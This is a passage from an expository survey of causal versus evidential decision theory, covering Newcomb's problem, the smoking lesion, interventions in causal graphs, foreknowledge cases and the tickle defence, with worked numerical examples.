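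In Newcomb's problem, the disagreement persists even if both sides accept that the predictor is 99% reliable and that the choice has no effect on the boxes. The arguments from riches and from dominance are therefore about which rule to use. The smoking lesion could belong in either category, because the two rules conflict if the agent thinks the statistics for smokers in general apply to her, but agree if she thinks her decision is unconnected with the lesion.

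*Supposition and Choice* narrows the dispute about the rule to how an agent should revise her beliefs when she supposes that she performs an act, since both theories can use the same definition of expected value. Stern suggests that even this difference may be unnecessary, because a two-boxer could agree to maximise conditional expectation but insist on conditioning on a genuine choice, meaning one that none of the other factors under consideration causes.

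## Whether making a decision is an intervention

The idea that causal and evidential decision theorists could follow one rule goes back to the philosopher Clark Glymour and a student, Christopher Meek, who argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate over Newcomb's problem was misplaced. They proposed that an agent always maximises conditional expectation. She conditions on the act itself if her choice is an event with ordinary causes, and on intervening to bring the act about if deciding is an intervention. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, quotes their diagnosis that the two camps share the same principles of rational choice but disagree about whether deciding is an intervention, as causal decision theorists believe it is.

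Treating a decision as an intervention would let a two-boxer keep the principle that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off, which Stern calls a truism in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*. Taking one box has a higher expected payoff than taking both, but intervening to take one box has a lower expected payoff than intervening to take both.

Glymour and Meek think that whether a decision is an intervention depends on the situation, so the same agent might rightly follow causal advice in one problem and evidential advice in another. Pearl holds that anyone with a real decision to make should regard herself as intervening.

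### An intervention variable for the smoking lesion

Adding a variable I to the smoking-lesion graph shows how the proposal works. I can take the values "smoke", "abstain" or "off". If it is "smoke" or "abstain", it sets the act regardless of the lesion. If it is "off", the lesion influences smoking as usual. I is exogenous, meaning that no arrows run into it, and its only outgoing arrow runs to smoking.

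By the causal Markov condition, I is independent of the lesion, because neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Both cause smoking, but that would correlate them only if the agent already knew whether she would smoke, and she is still deliberating.

The algebra adds one factor to the earlier derivation of the adjustment formula. With g for the state of the lesion and i for the value of I,

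P(g, i, a, y) = P(g) P(i) P(a | g, i) P(y | a, g).

Summing over a and y leaves P(g, i) = P(g) P(i), so P(g | i) = P(g). When I sets the act to a, the probability of the outcome is therefore

P(y | I = a) = Σ P(y | a, g) P(g), summing over g,

which is the adjustment formula for P(y | do(a)). The agent's credence in the lesion stays at 0.2 whether she conditions on I = smoke or on I = abstain, so smoking is again worth −4 and abstaining −14. An agent who maximises conditional expectation now smokes, because she conditions on intervening to smoke instead of on smoking.

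Suppose that 10% of people intervene, half of them to smoke and half not to, and that everyone else smokes at the usual rates. Someone who learns that a stranger smokes should be about 46% confident that the stranger has the lesion. If she then learns that the stranger intervened, her confidence should fall back to 20%, because the intervention fully accounts for the smoking. Once someone is known to smoke, evidence of an intervention is evidence against the lesion, which is why the derivation applies only to an agent who doesn't yet know what she will do.

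### The act, the intervention and the supposition

Smoking is an event that can have various causes, and one possible cause is a separate event, intervening to smoke. Both events have probabilities, so the agent can condition on either. The supposition do(smoke) is an instruction to alter the graph and recalculate, not an event. The notation P(y | do(a)) uses the same vertical bar as a conditional probability, but Stern points out in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that it need not stand for one. Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* likewise treats ordinary conditioning and "causal conditioning" as separate operators.

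Conditioning on I = a and supposing do(a) gave the same numbers in the smoking example. The results can differ when the agent is unsure of the underlying chances or already knows about some effect of her act, since she may then find correlations that survive an intervention. Conditioning on I = a also makes sense only if the agent has some credence that such an intervention will happen. An agent who was certain that nobody ever intervenes could still suppose do(a), because that requires only a graph.

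Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, tries to close the gap by showing that probabilities after an intervention can take the form of conditional probabilities. Take a model in which the exogenous variables, written together as u, determine everything else. Then

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u), summing over u.

This has the same form as the adjustment formula, with all the exogenous variables in place of the common cause. An agent can use it without knowing the whole graph, as long as she knows which variables are exogenous. Huber interprets the formula as conditioning on more information than the act alone, namely that someone has made *a* true while leaving the background conditions as they were. Huber concludes that causal decision theory, in Glymour and Meek's version, is a kind of evidential decision theory that takes account of all the agent's evidence.

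The formula doesn't show that an agent has this extra evidence. It weights the background conditions by P(u) rather than P(u | a), and the two calculations differ precisely in this choice of weights. An evidentialist would have reason to use P(u) if she knew that she was bringing about the act by an intervention. Huber says that agents often know this, but a Newcomb player who believes that the predictor has understood her has evidence that her act is not an intervention.

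If the exogenous variables determine everything else, they also determine the act. Given any u, all acts but one then have probability zero, so P(y | a, u) is undefined for those acts. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, avoids this problem by giving positive probability to possibilities that violate the model's equations. An agent who was certain that the equations governed her own choice couldn't give positive probability to possibilities in which her choice violated them.

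### Acts from outside and actions from inside

In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of *Causality*, Pearl supports the view that every decision is an intervention by distinguishing acts from actions. An act is what an observer sees from outside. It has causes, so the observer can predict it and treat it as evidence about the person's motives. An action is an option that an agent considers from inside, while she is deliberating. It can't be evidence of anything yet, because she hasn't settled whether to perform it, and once she performs it, it becomes an act. Pearl attributes Newcomb's problem to confusing the two. Stern quotes Pearl as saying that interventions "change the probabilities that acts normally obey".

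This describes something real about deliberation, but it contrasts two points of view, whereas whether a choice is an intervention in Glymour and Meek's sense depends on what causes it. If the lesion influences people's decisions to smoke, it still does so when one of them considers the decision from her own point of view. Perhaps she can't use her decision as evidence before she has made it, but that is a claim about what a deliberating agent can know, and it would need its own argument. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can certainly foresee that after taking one box she will have excellent evidence that it contains the million, and evidentialists think she should choose with that in mind.

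### Choices that nothing outside the graph can set

Wolfgang Schwarz made two objections to Glymour and Meek's proposal in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* (2017). One concerns a Newcomb player whose choice is fully determined by her general disposition to take one box or to take both. The predictor still makes mistakes, because the predictor's evidence is an imperfect sign of that disposition. All the error is therefore on the predictor's side of the causal graph, and no exogenous variable is available to set the choice. Intervening to take one box then has probability zero, so the conditional expectation given that intervention is undefined.

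The player still has to decide. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, although almost nobody thinks they have libertarian free will, and that an adequate decision theory shouldn't presuppose such free will.

Glymour and Meek could accept this example, since their proposal implies that a player who can't intervene should condition on the act and so take one box. But they would then struggle to claim that their proposal explains what divides the two camps. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes here too, because the choice still has no effect on what the opaque box contains. The dominance argument doesn't depend on where choices come from. She can also calculate E[U | do(a)] by deleting the arrow from the disposition to the choice, even if no one could really intervene. So she and a one-boxer could agree that no intervention occurs and still disagree about what to do.

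Stern describes several other players who can't intervene, and thinks they should all take one box. In the first case, the predictor is right in every possible situation, not just in every case so far. No outside factor could set the choice, because it would sometimes make the prediction wrong. In the second, the predictor is right 95% of the time and the error is irreducibly random, so each choice has a 95% chance of matching the prediction whatever else is true. The expected value is then $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. In the third, the predictor is also right 95% of the time, and goes wrong only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The player doesn't control the air pressure, so these errors give her no reason to think she is intervening.

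The last two cases show that a predictor's mistakes aren't enough to establish that players can intervene, because it matters what causes the mistakes. Stern thinks all these players have a decision to make, because each option is still possible as far as they know and deciding will rule one out. But some philosophers deny that such predictable choices are real choices.

Schwarz's other objection grants that something outside the graph can set the choice. Suppose that random electrical fluctuations in the player's muscles sometimes make her take one box, whatever her disposition. These fluctuations are exogenous and have no connection with the prediction, so they meet the technical definition of an intervention. Conditioning on an intervention to take one box then means conditioning on a fluctuation that makes her take one box. But the player doesn't control these fluctuations, and they may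 not respond to what she believes or wants, so learning how well things go after one doesn't tell her how to choose.

The obvious repair is to require, as Stern's account does, that the intervention be something the agent does. To regard herself as intervening, an agent must believe that causes outside the graph can set her act and that the intention she forms by deliberating is one of them. This rules out the twitch, but it also makes it hard for the player in Newcomb's problem to count as intervening. Her intention should respond to her beliefs and desires, since otherwise it is no better than a twitch. But it must also be independent of whatever the predictor studied, which for a good predictor would presumably include those beliefs and desires.

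In ordinary decisions, an intention can easily meet both requirements. Stern's example is Moriah, who wants to dye her skin yellowish for a Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more likely to be tired. Moriah's intention comes from her wish to look like a zombie, which has nothing to do with her iron level. She can therefore regard her decision as an intervention on the graph that contains iron deficiency, skin colour and fatigue, and it would be silly to avoid the dye for fear of fatigue.

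For this to be true, the causes of her decision only have to be unconnected with the other variables in the graph, which is compatible with determinism. The same decision may not be an intervention on a larger graph, such as one that includes the reasons why some children love Halloween, and it isn't one on a complete graph of a deterministic universe. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, notice a circularity. An action is an intervention on a variable if it affects everything else only through that variable, so the question of whether it is one already refers to a causal model. An agent therefore can't first establish that she is intervening and then use that fact to work out the causal structure of her situation.

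### Being partly confident that one is intervening

*Decision and Intervention* (Stern 2019) argues that decision theory should also advise an agent who is unsure whether her decision is an intervention. Suppose 100 people face Newcomb's problem, and ten of them have temporarily received libertarian free will without knowing it. The predictor correctly predicts the choices of the other ninety and half of the ten, so its overall accuracy is 95%. Each player should be 10% confident that her decision is an intervention.

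A simple rule for such players would average the two expectations. If C is the agent's confidence that she is intervening, the value of an act is

C × E[U | do(a)] + (1 − C) × E[U | a],

where the second expectation is the one for people who don't intervene. In this game, the rule favours one-boxing by $999,000 × (1 − C) − $1,000 × C, which is $899,000 when C is 0.1. A player should take both boxes only if she is more than 99.9% confident that she is intervening. In the smoking-lesion problem the two expectations favour opposite acts by almost equal margins, so the agent should smoke if she is more than about 50% confident. Doubt about intervening can therefore reverse the causal theorist's advice, and in Newcomb's problem a very small doubt is enough.

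Stern rejects the simple rule because it treats different ways of failing to intervene as the same. Suppose Moriah also knows that children obsessed with Halloween tend to have yellowish skin and get ostracised at school, although the skin colour doesn't cause the ostracism. She doesn't know whether she is obsessed. An obsession might be influencing her intention to use the dye, so she can't be sure she is intervening on this larger graph. She is still sure that iron deficiency doesn't influence her intention.

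The simple rule ignores that difference. Suppose 40% of people with yellowish skin suffer from fatigue, compared with 10% of people in general, and Moriah is 50% confident that she is intervening. The rule puts her risk of fatigue if she uses the dye at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, although she knows the correct figure is 0.1.

Stern's generalised rule replaces the act with the intention to perform it, and calculates

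U(a) = Σ P(K) V(I = a, K), summing over K.

Each K is a causal hypothesis, made up of a graph and its objective chances. I is now the agent's intention, which has causes within the graph on some hypotheses and none on others. V(I = a, K) is the average value of what happens, given that she intends a and that K is true. She averages these values across the hypotheses, weighting each by the credence she had in that hypothesis before choosing.

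Suppose the costume is worth 2 to Moriah and ostracism −10. On one hypothesis nothing in the graph causes her intention, and her chance of ostracism is 0.2 whatever she intends. On the other, a possible obsession influences her intention, and the chance is 0.5 if she intends to use the dye and 0.1 if she doesn't. Let her credence in the second hypothesis be 0.3. Then

use the dye: 2 − 10 × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = −0.9

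leave it off: −10 × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1) = −1.7.

She should use the dye unless her credence in the second hypothesis is above 0.5. Her risk of fatigue makes no difference, because neither hypothesis connects her intention with iron deficiency.

Stern supports this rule with a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she believes that only a psychopath would press the button, and she doesn't want to die. Suppose her initial credence that she is a psychopath is 1%, and that success is worth 10 and her own death −100. The interventional expectation of pressing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, compared with 0 for not pressing, yet most philosophers think that she shouldn't press. Stern's rule also implies that she shouldn't, because she is certain that only psychopaths press. She is therefore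 certain that her decision to press wouldn't be an intervention, and she should expect to die if she presses.

Stern's rule is less popular when applied to the smoking lesion, because it may require the agent to abstain if she suspects that the lesion influences her intentions, and most philosophers think she should smoke. Stern suggests that people assume by default that they are intervening, and that only some examples make them question this. An agent who intervenes to smoke is better off whether or not she has the lesion, so she never has to ask how likely it is. An agent who intervenes to press the button does have to ask how likely she is to be a psychopath, which reminds her that pressing would be a sign of psychopathy. This may explain why people react differently to the two cases, but it doesn't show that their reaction to the smoking case is mistaken. A causal decision theorist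 can reply that even if the lesion influences the agent's intention, her intention has no influence on whether she gets cancer.

What the rule recommends also depends on what the causal hypotheses specify. Schwarz observes that by the time a Newcomb player chooses, the contents of the opaque box are naturally no longer a matter of chance. Each hypothesis could therefore specify whether the million is in the box. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every such hypothesis, so a player who averages over them will take both boxes even if she is certain that she isn't intervening. To get one-boxing from Stern's rule, she has to use broader hypotheses, which specify how choices and predictions are generally related but not what is in the box in front of her.

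## When an intervention is still evidence about what it cannot affect

Glymour and Meek's proposal relies on an intervention being independent of everything it doesn't affect. Even if an agent is certain her decision is an intervention, that independence can fail if she is unsure of the chances involved or already knows about some effect of her choice.

### Uncertainty about the chances

Schwarz has an example of the first kind in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. An act and a good outcome have a common cause, and the act doesn't influence the outcome. The agent will intervene either to perform the act or to refrain from it. She knows this causal structure but not the chances, meaning the objective probabilities of the events in it. She divides her credence equally between two hypotheses:

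| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she intervenes to perform the act | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the good outcome | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The intervention and the outcome are independent given each hypothesis. Her credence in the outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and her credence that she will intervene to perform the act is also 0.5.

Now suppose she learns that she intervenes to perform the act. This is much more likely on the first hypothesis, so by Bayes' theorem her credence in that hypothesis rises to

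P(H1 | I) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9.

Her credence in the good outcome is then

P(outcome | I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she learned that she intervenes to refrain, her credence in the outcome would fall to 0.18. Her intervention has no causal connection with the outcome, but it is evidence about which hypothesis is true, and the outcome is more likely on one hypothesis than the other.

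This can lead her to waste money. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 and the act costs 10. Conditional on her interventions, the expected value of performing the act is 82 − 10 = 72 and that of refraining is 18, so she performs it. Yet performing it lowers her expected value by 10 whichever hypothesis is true, from 90 to 80 under the first and from 10 to 0 under the second.

Her credences need not be at fault, since Stern gives an ordinary example in which the same reasoning is sensible. Two meteorologists forecast the weather in New Orleans and the air quality in Shanghai. One puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and the other puts both at 0.4. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which, so you should start out 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should become two-thirds confident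 in the first meteorologist, and therefore about 67% confident of bad air. This reasoning holds even if you are certain that the weather in New Orleans has no connection with the air in Shanghai.

Stern concludes that the causal Markov condition applies to chances and not directly to credences. The example doesn't depend on the two cities' weather, which might have some distant common cause. It works just as well if the second forecast is about whether a European team will win the next World Cup. When an agent is unsure of the chances but has a view about which candidate set of chances is correct, averaging the sets into one credence seems right. For example, if you are 50% confident that a coin is fair and 50% confident that it has two heads, it is reasonable to be 75% confident that it will land heads. If she has no view about which set is correct, it may be reasonable to keep the sets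 separate.

### Averaging over causal hypotheses

The agent in Schwarz's example goes wrong by letting her choice change her credences in the two hypotheses. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids this by adapting Lewis's version of causal decision theory. The expected utility of an act is

U(a) = Σ P(K) V(do(a), K), summing over K.

Each K is a causal hypothesis, weighted by the agent's credence in it before she chooses, as in Stern's later rule for agents who are unsure whether they are intervening. Here V(do(a), K) assumes that she intervenes to do a. In Schwarz's example both hypotheses keep their weight of 0.5, so performing the act is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40 and refraining is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50, which means she should refrain.

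The theory also answers the philosopher James Joyce's practical objection to Lewis's theory, that nobody can keep a full dependency hypothesis in mind. Causal hypotheses can be much smaller. In the smoking-lesion problem, the agent can use a graph with only the lesion, smoking and cancer, as long as it leaves out no common cause of any two of them.

Whether interventional expectation has the same flaw as conditioning depends on how the agent combines her hypotheses. Stern criticises Pearl's rule by treating P(y | do(a)) as a credence conditional on an intervention, which is 0.82 in Schwarz's example. But the agent could instead calculate P(y | do(a)) on each hypothesis separately and average the results using her prior credences, which gives 0.5. The adjustment formula gives the same result if the hypothesis is among the common factors she adjusts for. Interventionist decision theory maximises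 E[U | do(a)] calculated in this way.

But it is no longer a conditional expectation, so Glymour and Meek can't use it to reconcile the two camps. In Schwarz's example, two people can agree that the agent intervenes and still disagree about whether to use 0.82 or 0.5. Schwarz therefore thinks the example refutes Glymour and Meek's diagnosis.

### Whether the interventions are redundant

Schwarz also argues that interventionist decision theory takes two precautions where one would be enough. It weights the hypotheses by prior credence, which removes any correlation between the act and the hypotheses, and it replaces the act with an intervention, which removes any correlation between the act and its causes within each hypothesis. The second precaution is unnecessary if the hypotheses specify what is in Newcomb's opaque box, since averaging over them already favours two-boxing. Without the intervention,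 Schwarz's objections about determined choices and muscle twitches no longer arise, and the theory is essentially that of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal graphs as the dependency hypotheses.

A conversation with Stern made Schwarz less confident of this. *IDT again* explains that standard causal models may not allow such detailed hypotheses. The graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the prediction to the contents of the box. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the box is empty, the box is empty whatever the prediction was, so the arrow is redundant. Including it violates the minimality condition, a common assumption in causal modelling that rules out a graph if it would still satisfy the causal Markov condition without one of its arrows.

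We could keep the arrow by insisting that the contents still depend on the prediction, even though the box is certain to be empty. But then one-boxing would be evidence that the predictor foresaw it, and so evidence for the million. The detailed hypotheses were meant to remove this correlation. To block it, a model would need conditional probabilities that carry information from the prediction to the choice but not the other way, and standard models don't have these.

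A player who uses standard graphs and knows the predictor's accuracy therefore has only one hypothesis, and it doesn't specify what the box contains. The advice to take both boxes then depends entirely on whether she regards her decision as an intervention. Schwarz doubts that she can, because she should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides. Stern had already acknowledged that the theory gives causal advice only to agents who see themselves as intervening.

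This is a problem for standard causal graphs used as dependency hypotheses, not for causal decision theory in general. Lewis's hypotheses don't have to satisfy the minimality condition, so they can specify what is in the box. A player who averages over them therefore doesn't need interventions.

### Knowing an effect in advance

An intervention can also be misleading evidence when the agent knows about an effect of her choice before she chooses. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge about the future that the future events themselves cause. In these examples, it usually comes from an oracle who sees what will happen and reports it accurately. Foreknowledge may be impossible, but some people believe they have it, and a theory of rational choice should be able to guide their choices.

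Stern adapts the puzzle about underweight infants to make a decision of this kind. A pregnant woman who finds smoking slightly unpleasant is deciding whether to take it up. An oracle tells her that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, but so can a serious genetic condition, which smoking doesn't influence. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition and that the probability of low birth weight is as follows:

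| | Baby has the condition | Baby doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Mother smokes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mother doesn't smoke | 0.9 | 0.05 |

If she smokes, the probability that her baby is underweight and has the condition is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that it is underweight without the condition is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Given the oracle's news, the probability of the condition is therefore 0.09 / 0.54, or about 0.17. If she doesn't smoke, that probability is 0.09 / 0.135, or about 0.67.

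Smoking can't change the baby's genes, but these probabilities differ even if her decision is an intervention, because her intervention and the condition both cause low birth weight.

Let the condition be worth −100 to her and smoking −5, and assume that she cares about nothing else. Before hearing the news, she thought she was equally likely to smoke or not. Three proposals for using foreknowledge give these results:

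| | Probability of the condition if she smokes | If she doesn't | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Hitchcock | 0.17 | 0.67 | −21.7 | −66.7 |
| Gallow | 0.27 | 0.27 | −31.7 | −26.7 |
| Stern | 0.10 | 0.10 | −15 | −10 |

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock would have her first suppose an intervention and then condition on everything she knows, including the oracle's news. This preserves the misleading correlation, so by his method she should smoke.

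Gallow defends the orthodox causal approach, which reverses the order. The agent first conditions on everything she knows, which raises her credence that she has the condition from 0.1 to 0.27, and then asks what each act would bring about. Neither act would affect whether she has the condition, so the expected utility of smoking is lower by 5.

Stern would have her treat the low birth weight as if an outside intervention had produced it. This deletes the arrows into birth weight from both smoking and the condition, so the low birth weight is no longer evidence about either. Her credence in the condition stays at 0.1, and smoking is again worse by 5.

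Gallow objects to Hitchcock's approach with a case about Christmas presents. Santa has given a toy to either you or your sister and a lump of coal to the other. You have to put a decorative sticker on one of the presents, and an oracle tells you that the one you choose will contain the toy. If getting the toy is worth 1 and the coal 0, then on Hitchcock's rule putting the sticker on your own present is worth 1 and putting it on your sister's is worth 0. But the sticker doesn't move the toy, and an onlooker who could see inside the presents would think it pointless to pay to put the sticker on one rather than the other.

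This is the dominance argument again, and it won't persuade an evidentialist. But the case shows that Glymour and Meek's diagnosis is incomplete, because the two theories would still conflict over the sticker even if you were certain that your choice was an intervention. Gallow concludes that the dispute between the theories is about how to choose, not only about what causes choices.

### When the oracle's news depends on the choice

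Gallow and Stern agree about the pregnant woman but disagree about cases where what the agent foreknows may result from her choice. In one such case, a poor soldier must go into battle tomorrow and could spend her life savings on armour. Her chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without it. An oracle tells her that she will survive. Suppose survival is worth 10 and keeping her savings is worth 1.

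Under both Hitchcock's and Stern's rules, her survival is fixed, so buying the armour is worth 10, going without it is worth 11, and she should keep her money.

Gallow thinks this confuses knowing that she will survive with knowing that she would survive whatever she did. If she is in fact going to buy the armour, it will probably save her life, and going without it would be worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If she isn't going to buy it, she will survive anyway, and buying it would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Let p be her credence that she will buy the armour. The two values are then

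buy: 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p

don't buy: 2p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 9p.

Buying is better if p is above 0.2, so causal decision theory's advice depends on what she expects to do. Gallow considers this a defect, but one that causal decision theory already has in cases without foreknowledge.

A simpler case seems to count more heavily against Stern's rule. The agent can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells her that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she treats this gain as the result of an outside intervention, she will be $100 richer whichever amount she takes, so taking $1 is just as good as taking $100.

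Stern replies that this misapplies the rule. In cases like this, the agent can be certain that the news is true because of the choice she is about to make, so she has no genuine choice and the standards of practical rationality don't apply to her. This reply avoids the conclusion that the rule endorses taking $1, but it is hard to believe that someone with $1 and $100 in front of her has no rational way to choose between them.

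Stern's method works better when the agent's evidence does not come from her choice. Suppose a test shows that a patient's lungs are already black, and she consults a statistical model in which smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. If the model includes only the future state of her lungs, her test result looks like foreknowledge of an effect of smoking. She is then right to treat the result as an outside intervention, because her present decision did not blacken her lungs.

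### Conditions on genuine choice

Stern's more recent work tries to keep conditional expectation by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. It proposes two possible conditions:

- Chance Transparency: a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that she will choose each option.
- Chance Indifference: a choice is genuine only if all the options have the same chance.

An agent who believes that her options have equal chances also knows what those chances are, so from her point of view Chance Indifference includes Chance Transparency. The reverse isn't true, because she could be certain that she has a 70% chance of smoking.

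Chance Transparency deals with uncertainty about the other chances. Suppose that an intervention X and an event Y are independent on every hypothesis, and that X has the same chance c on every hypothesis. Let the agent's credence in hypothesis i be wᵢ, and let Pᵢ be the probabilities on that hypothesis. Her credence that X and Y both happen is

P(X and Y) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(X) Pᵢ(Y) = c Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(Y) = c P(Y).

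Her credence in X alone is also c, because it is an average of numbers that all equal c. So P(X and Y) = P(X) P(Y), and X and Y are independent in her credences too.

In Schwarz's example, the chance of the intervention was 0.9 on one hypothesis and 0.1 on the other. If it had been 0.5 on both, learning that she intervenes would have given her no evidence about which hypothesis is true, and her credence in the good outcome would have stayed at 0.5.

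Glymour and Meek can't get the same result more simply by giving every intervention a chance of zero on every hypothesis, even though they treat interventions as hypothetical. If they did, the agent couldn't condition on an intervention, as Stern points out. She would have to suppose it counterfactually, and would no longer be maximising conditional expectation.

Chance Transparency doesn't help with foreknowledge, because the pregnant woman could be certain of all the chances and still find that smoking is evidence against the genetic condition. Before the oracle speaks, her chance of smoking is 0.5. With the figures above, conditioning on the news raises it to 0.27 / 0.3375 = 0.8, because low birth weight is more likely if she smokes. She can be certain of this new chance too, so Chance Transparency still holds.

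Her options now have chances of 0.8 and 0.2, which violates Chance Indifference. Stern uses this violation to justify treating the news as the result of an outside intervention, which leaves both chances at 0.5 and so keeps her choice genuine. The same idea supports Stern's view that a choice must be evidentially autonomous, meaning that for the agent it is not evidence about anything already settled. But Chance Indifference doesn't show that an outside intervention caused the low birth weight. The agent has to set aside the possibility that her own choice will cause it, although she has good reason to take that possibility seriously.

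Both conditions are strong claims about agency. Stern supports Chance Transparency by citing the view that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. But a woman can know in this way that she is lighting a cigarette without knowing whether the chance that she would light it was 0.6 or 0.7. People trying to give up smoking are often unsure how likely they are to succeed, and that doesn't seem to prevent them from making a choice.

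Chance Indifference is even more demanding. Upbringing, genes and personality make people more likely to choose some options than others, as Stern acknowledges, and on this view a choice with any such inclination isn't genuine. An agent known for reasoning well will usually be more likely to choose the better option, so her good judgement would count against her having a genuine choice. What the condition requires also depends on how we list the options. If a woman can smoke or abstain, her chance of smoking must be one half. If she can smoke either of two brands or abstain, each option must have a chance of one third, so her chance of smoking must be two thirds.

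Stern doesn't insist that either condition is true, and suggests that if they are too demanding, this could be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory. The argument would apply only to causal decision theorists who want to maximise conditional expectation. Those willing to give that up can deal with unknown chances by averaging over hypotheses with their prior credences, and can advise the pregnant woman not to smoke, since smoking won't affect her baby's genes. Neither answer requires her to know the chance that she will smoke, or requires that chance to be one half.

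## How self-knowledge can make the two quantities agree

The tickle defence of evidential decision theory is another way to bring conditional expectation into line with causal advice, and it doesn't require any view about the chances of choices. An act is evidence about a common cause only for someone who doesn't already know what she could learn from the act. If the common cause works through something the agent can notice in herself, such as a craving, she can take that into account before she chooses, and her choice may then give her no further evidence about the cause.

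### An urge that screens off the lesion

Suppose the lesion in the smoking problem makes people smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke. The following division of 1,000 people fits the figures used earlier:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge and smoke | 160 | 160 |
| Feel the urge and abstain | 40 | 40 |
| Feel no urge and abstain | 0 | 600 |

Half of the smokers have the lesion, compared with 40 of the 680 abstainers, so smoking is evidence of the lesion. The difference comes entirely from the 600 people who never feel the urge. Among people who do feel it, half of the smokers and half of the abstainers have the lesion, so the urge screens off smoking from the lesion.

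An agent who notices the urge should therefore be 50% confident that she has the lesion, whether or not she smokes. Her probability of cancer is 0.275 in both cases, the same as for smokers in general, and the conditional expectations are

smoke: 10 − 27.5 = −17.5

abstain: 0 − 27.5 = −27.5.

The interventional expectations match the conditional ones, because her credence in the lesion is now 0.5 in both calculations. The urge lowers the expected utility of both options by the same amount. An agent who feels no urge can be sure that she doesn't have the lesion. She should also smoke, since smoking is then worth 5 and abstaining −5.

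The tickle defence gets its name from an imaginary version of Newcomb's problem in which the player feels a tickle if and only if the million is in the box. A player who could rely on the tickle would take both boxes whether she calculated conditional or interventional expected utility.

### Knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires

Most decisions don't involve a tickle. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent can always use her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires instead. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle. Khan (2023) sets out the argument formally in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause, A the act and S the state she cares about.

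1. The common cause can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. The agent knows T, so in her credences P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Independence is symmetrical, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. The act was evidence about the state only because it was evidence about the common cause, so P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

Both theories then use the same probabilities, and an evidentialist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

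The first step assumes that the common cause doesn't change which decision rule the agent follows. Eells thought a rational agent could ignore the possibility that it does, because her training and general makeup would influence her reasoning far more than the common cause would. The first step fails for a different reason in Papineau's example of an undetectable chemical, which bypasses people's beliefs and desires and affects whether they carry out their decisions.

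Lewis objected to the second step. He accepted that a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Someone may not know how strong her desires are until she acts. If a smoker mistakes a craving for boredom, lighting a cigarette can still give her evidence of the craving, and therefore of the lesion.

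Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that causal decision theory is also demanding, because it requires credences about everything that might depend on the agent's acts. A fair comparison would use the best version of each theory. That seems right if we want to know what an ideal agent should do under each theory. But however badly the confused smoker understands her motives, a causal decision theorist can tell her that smoking won't give her cancer, while an evidentialist can't recommend smoking on that basis until she understands herself better.

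### Deliberation in Newcomb's problem

Eells's argument doesn't explain how the agent comes to know T, and her beliefs may change while she deliberates. Skyrms modelled this process, assuming that she can have credences about what she will do. She becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better, treats this as evidence about the state, and then evaluates the acts again.

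In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation as long as

P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes) > 0.001,

because one-boxing has to make up for the loss of a certain $1,000. Self-knowledge therefore leads an evidentialist to take both boxes only if it reduces this gap to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Skyrms assumed that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. For example, let p be her credence that she will take both boxes, and suppose the gap is 0.8 when p is one half and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p). One-boxing looks better at first, so p falls until it reaches about 0.0003, where the gap is 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If p fell any further, two-boxing would look better and p would rise again. So she ends up almost certain that she will take one box, but never completely certain. She settles on two-boxing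 only if she was more than 99.97% confident of it at the start.

Huttegger changes the model so that the gap between the two conditional probabilities closes as the agent learns about her own attitudes, whether or not she is close to a decision. She also keeps thinking when the acts look equally good. Suppose the probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1. One-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so she leans towards one box. When the probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.4, one-boxing is still ahead, by $600,000 to $401,000. But when they reach 0.5002 and 0.4998, two-boxing is ahead by $500,800 to $500,200. From then on she grows more confident that she will take both boxes.

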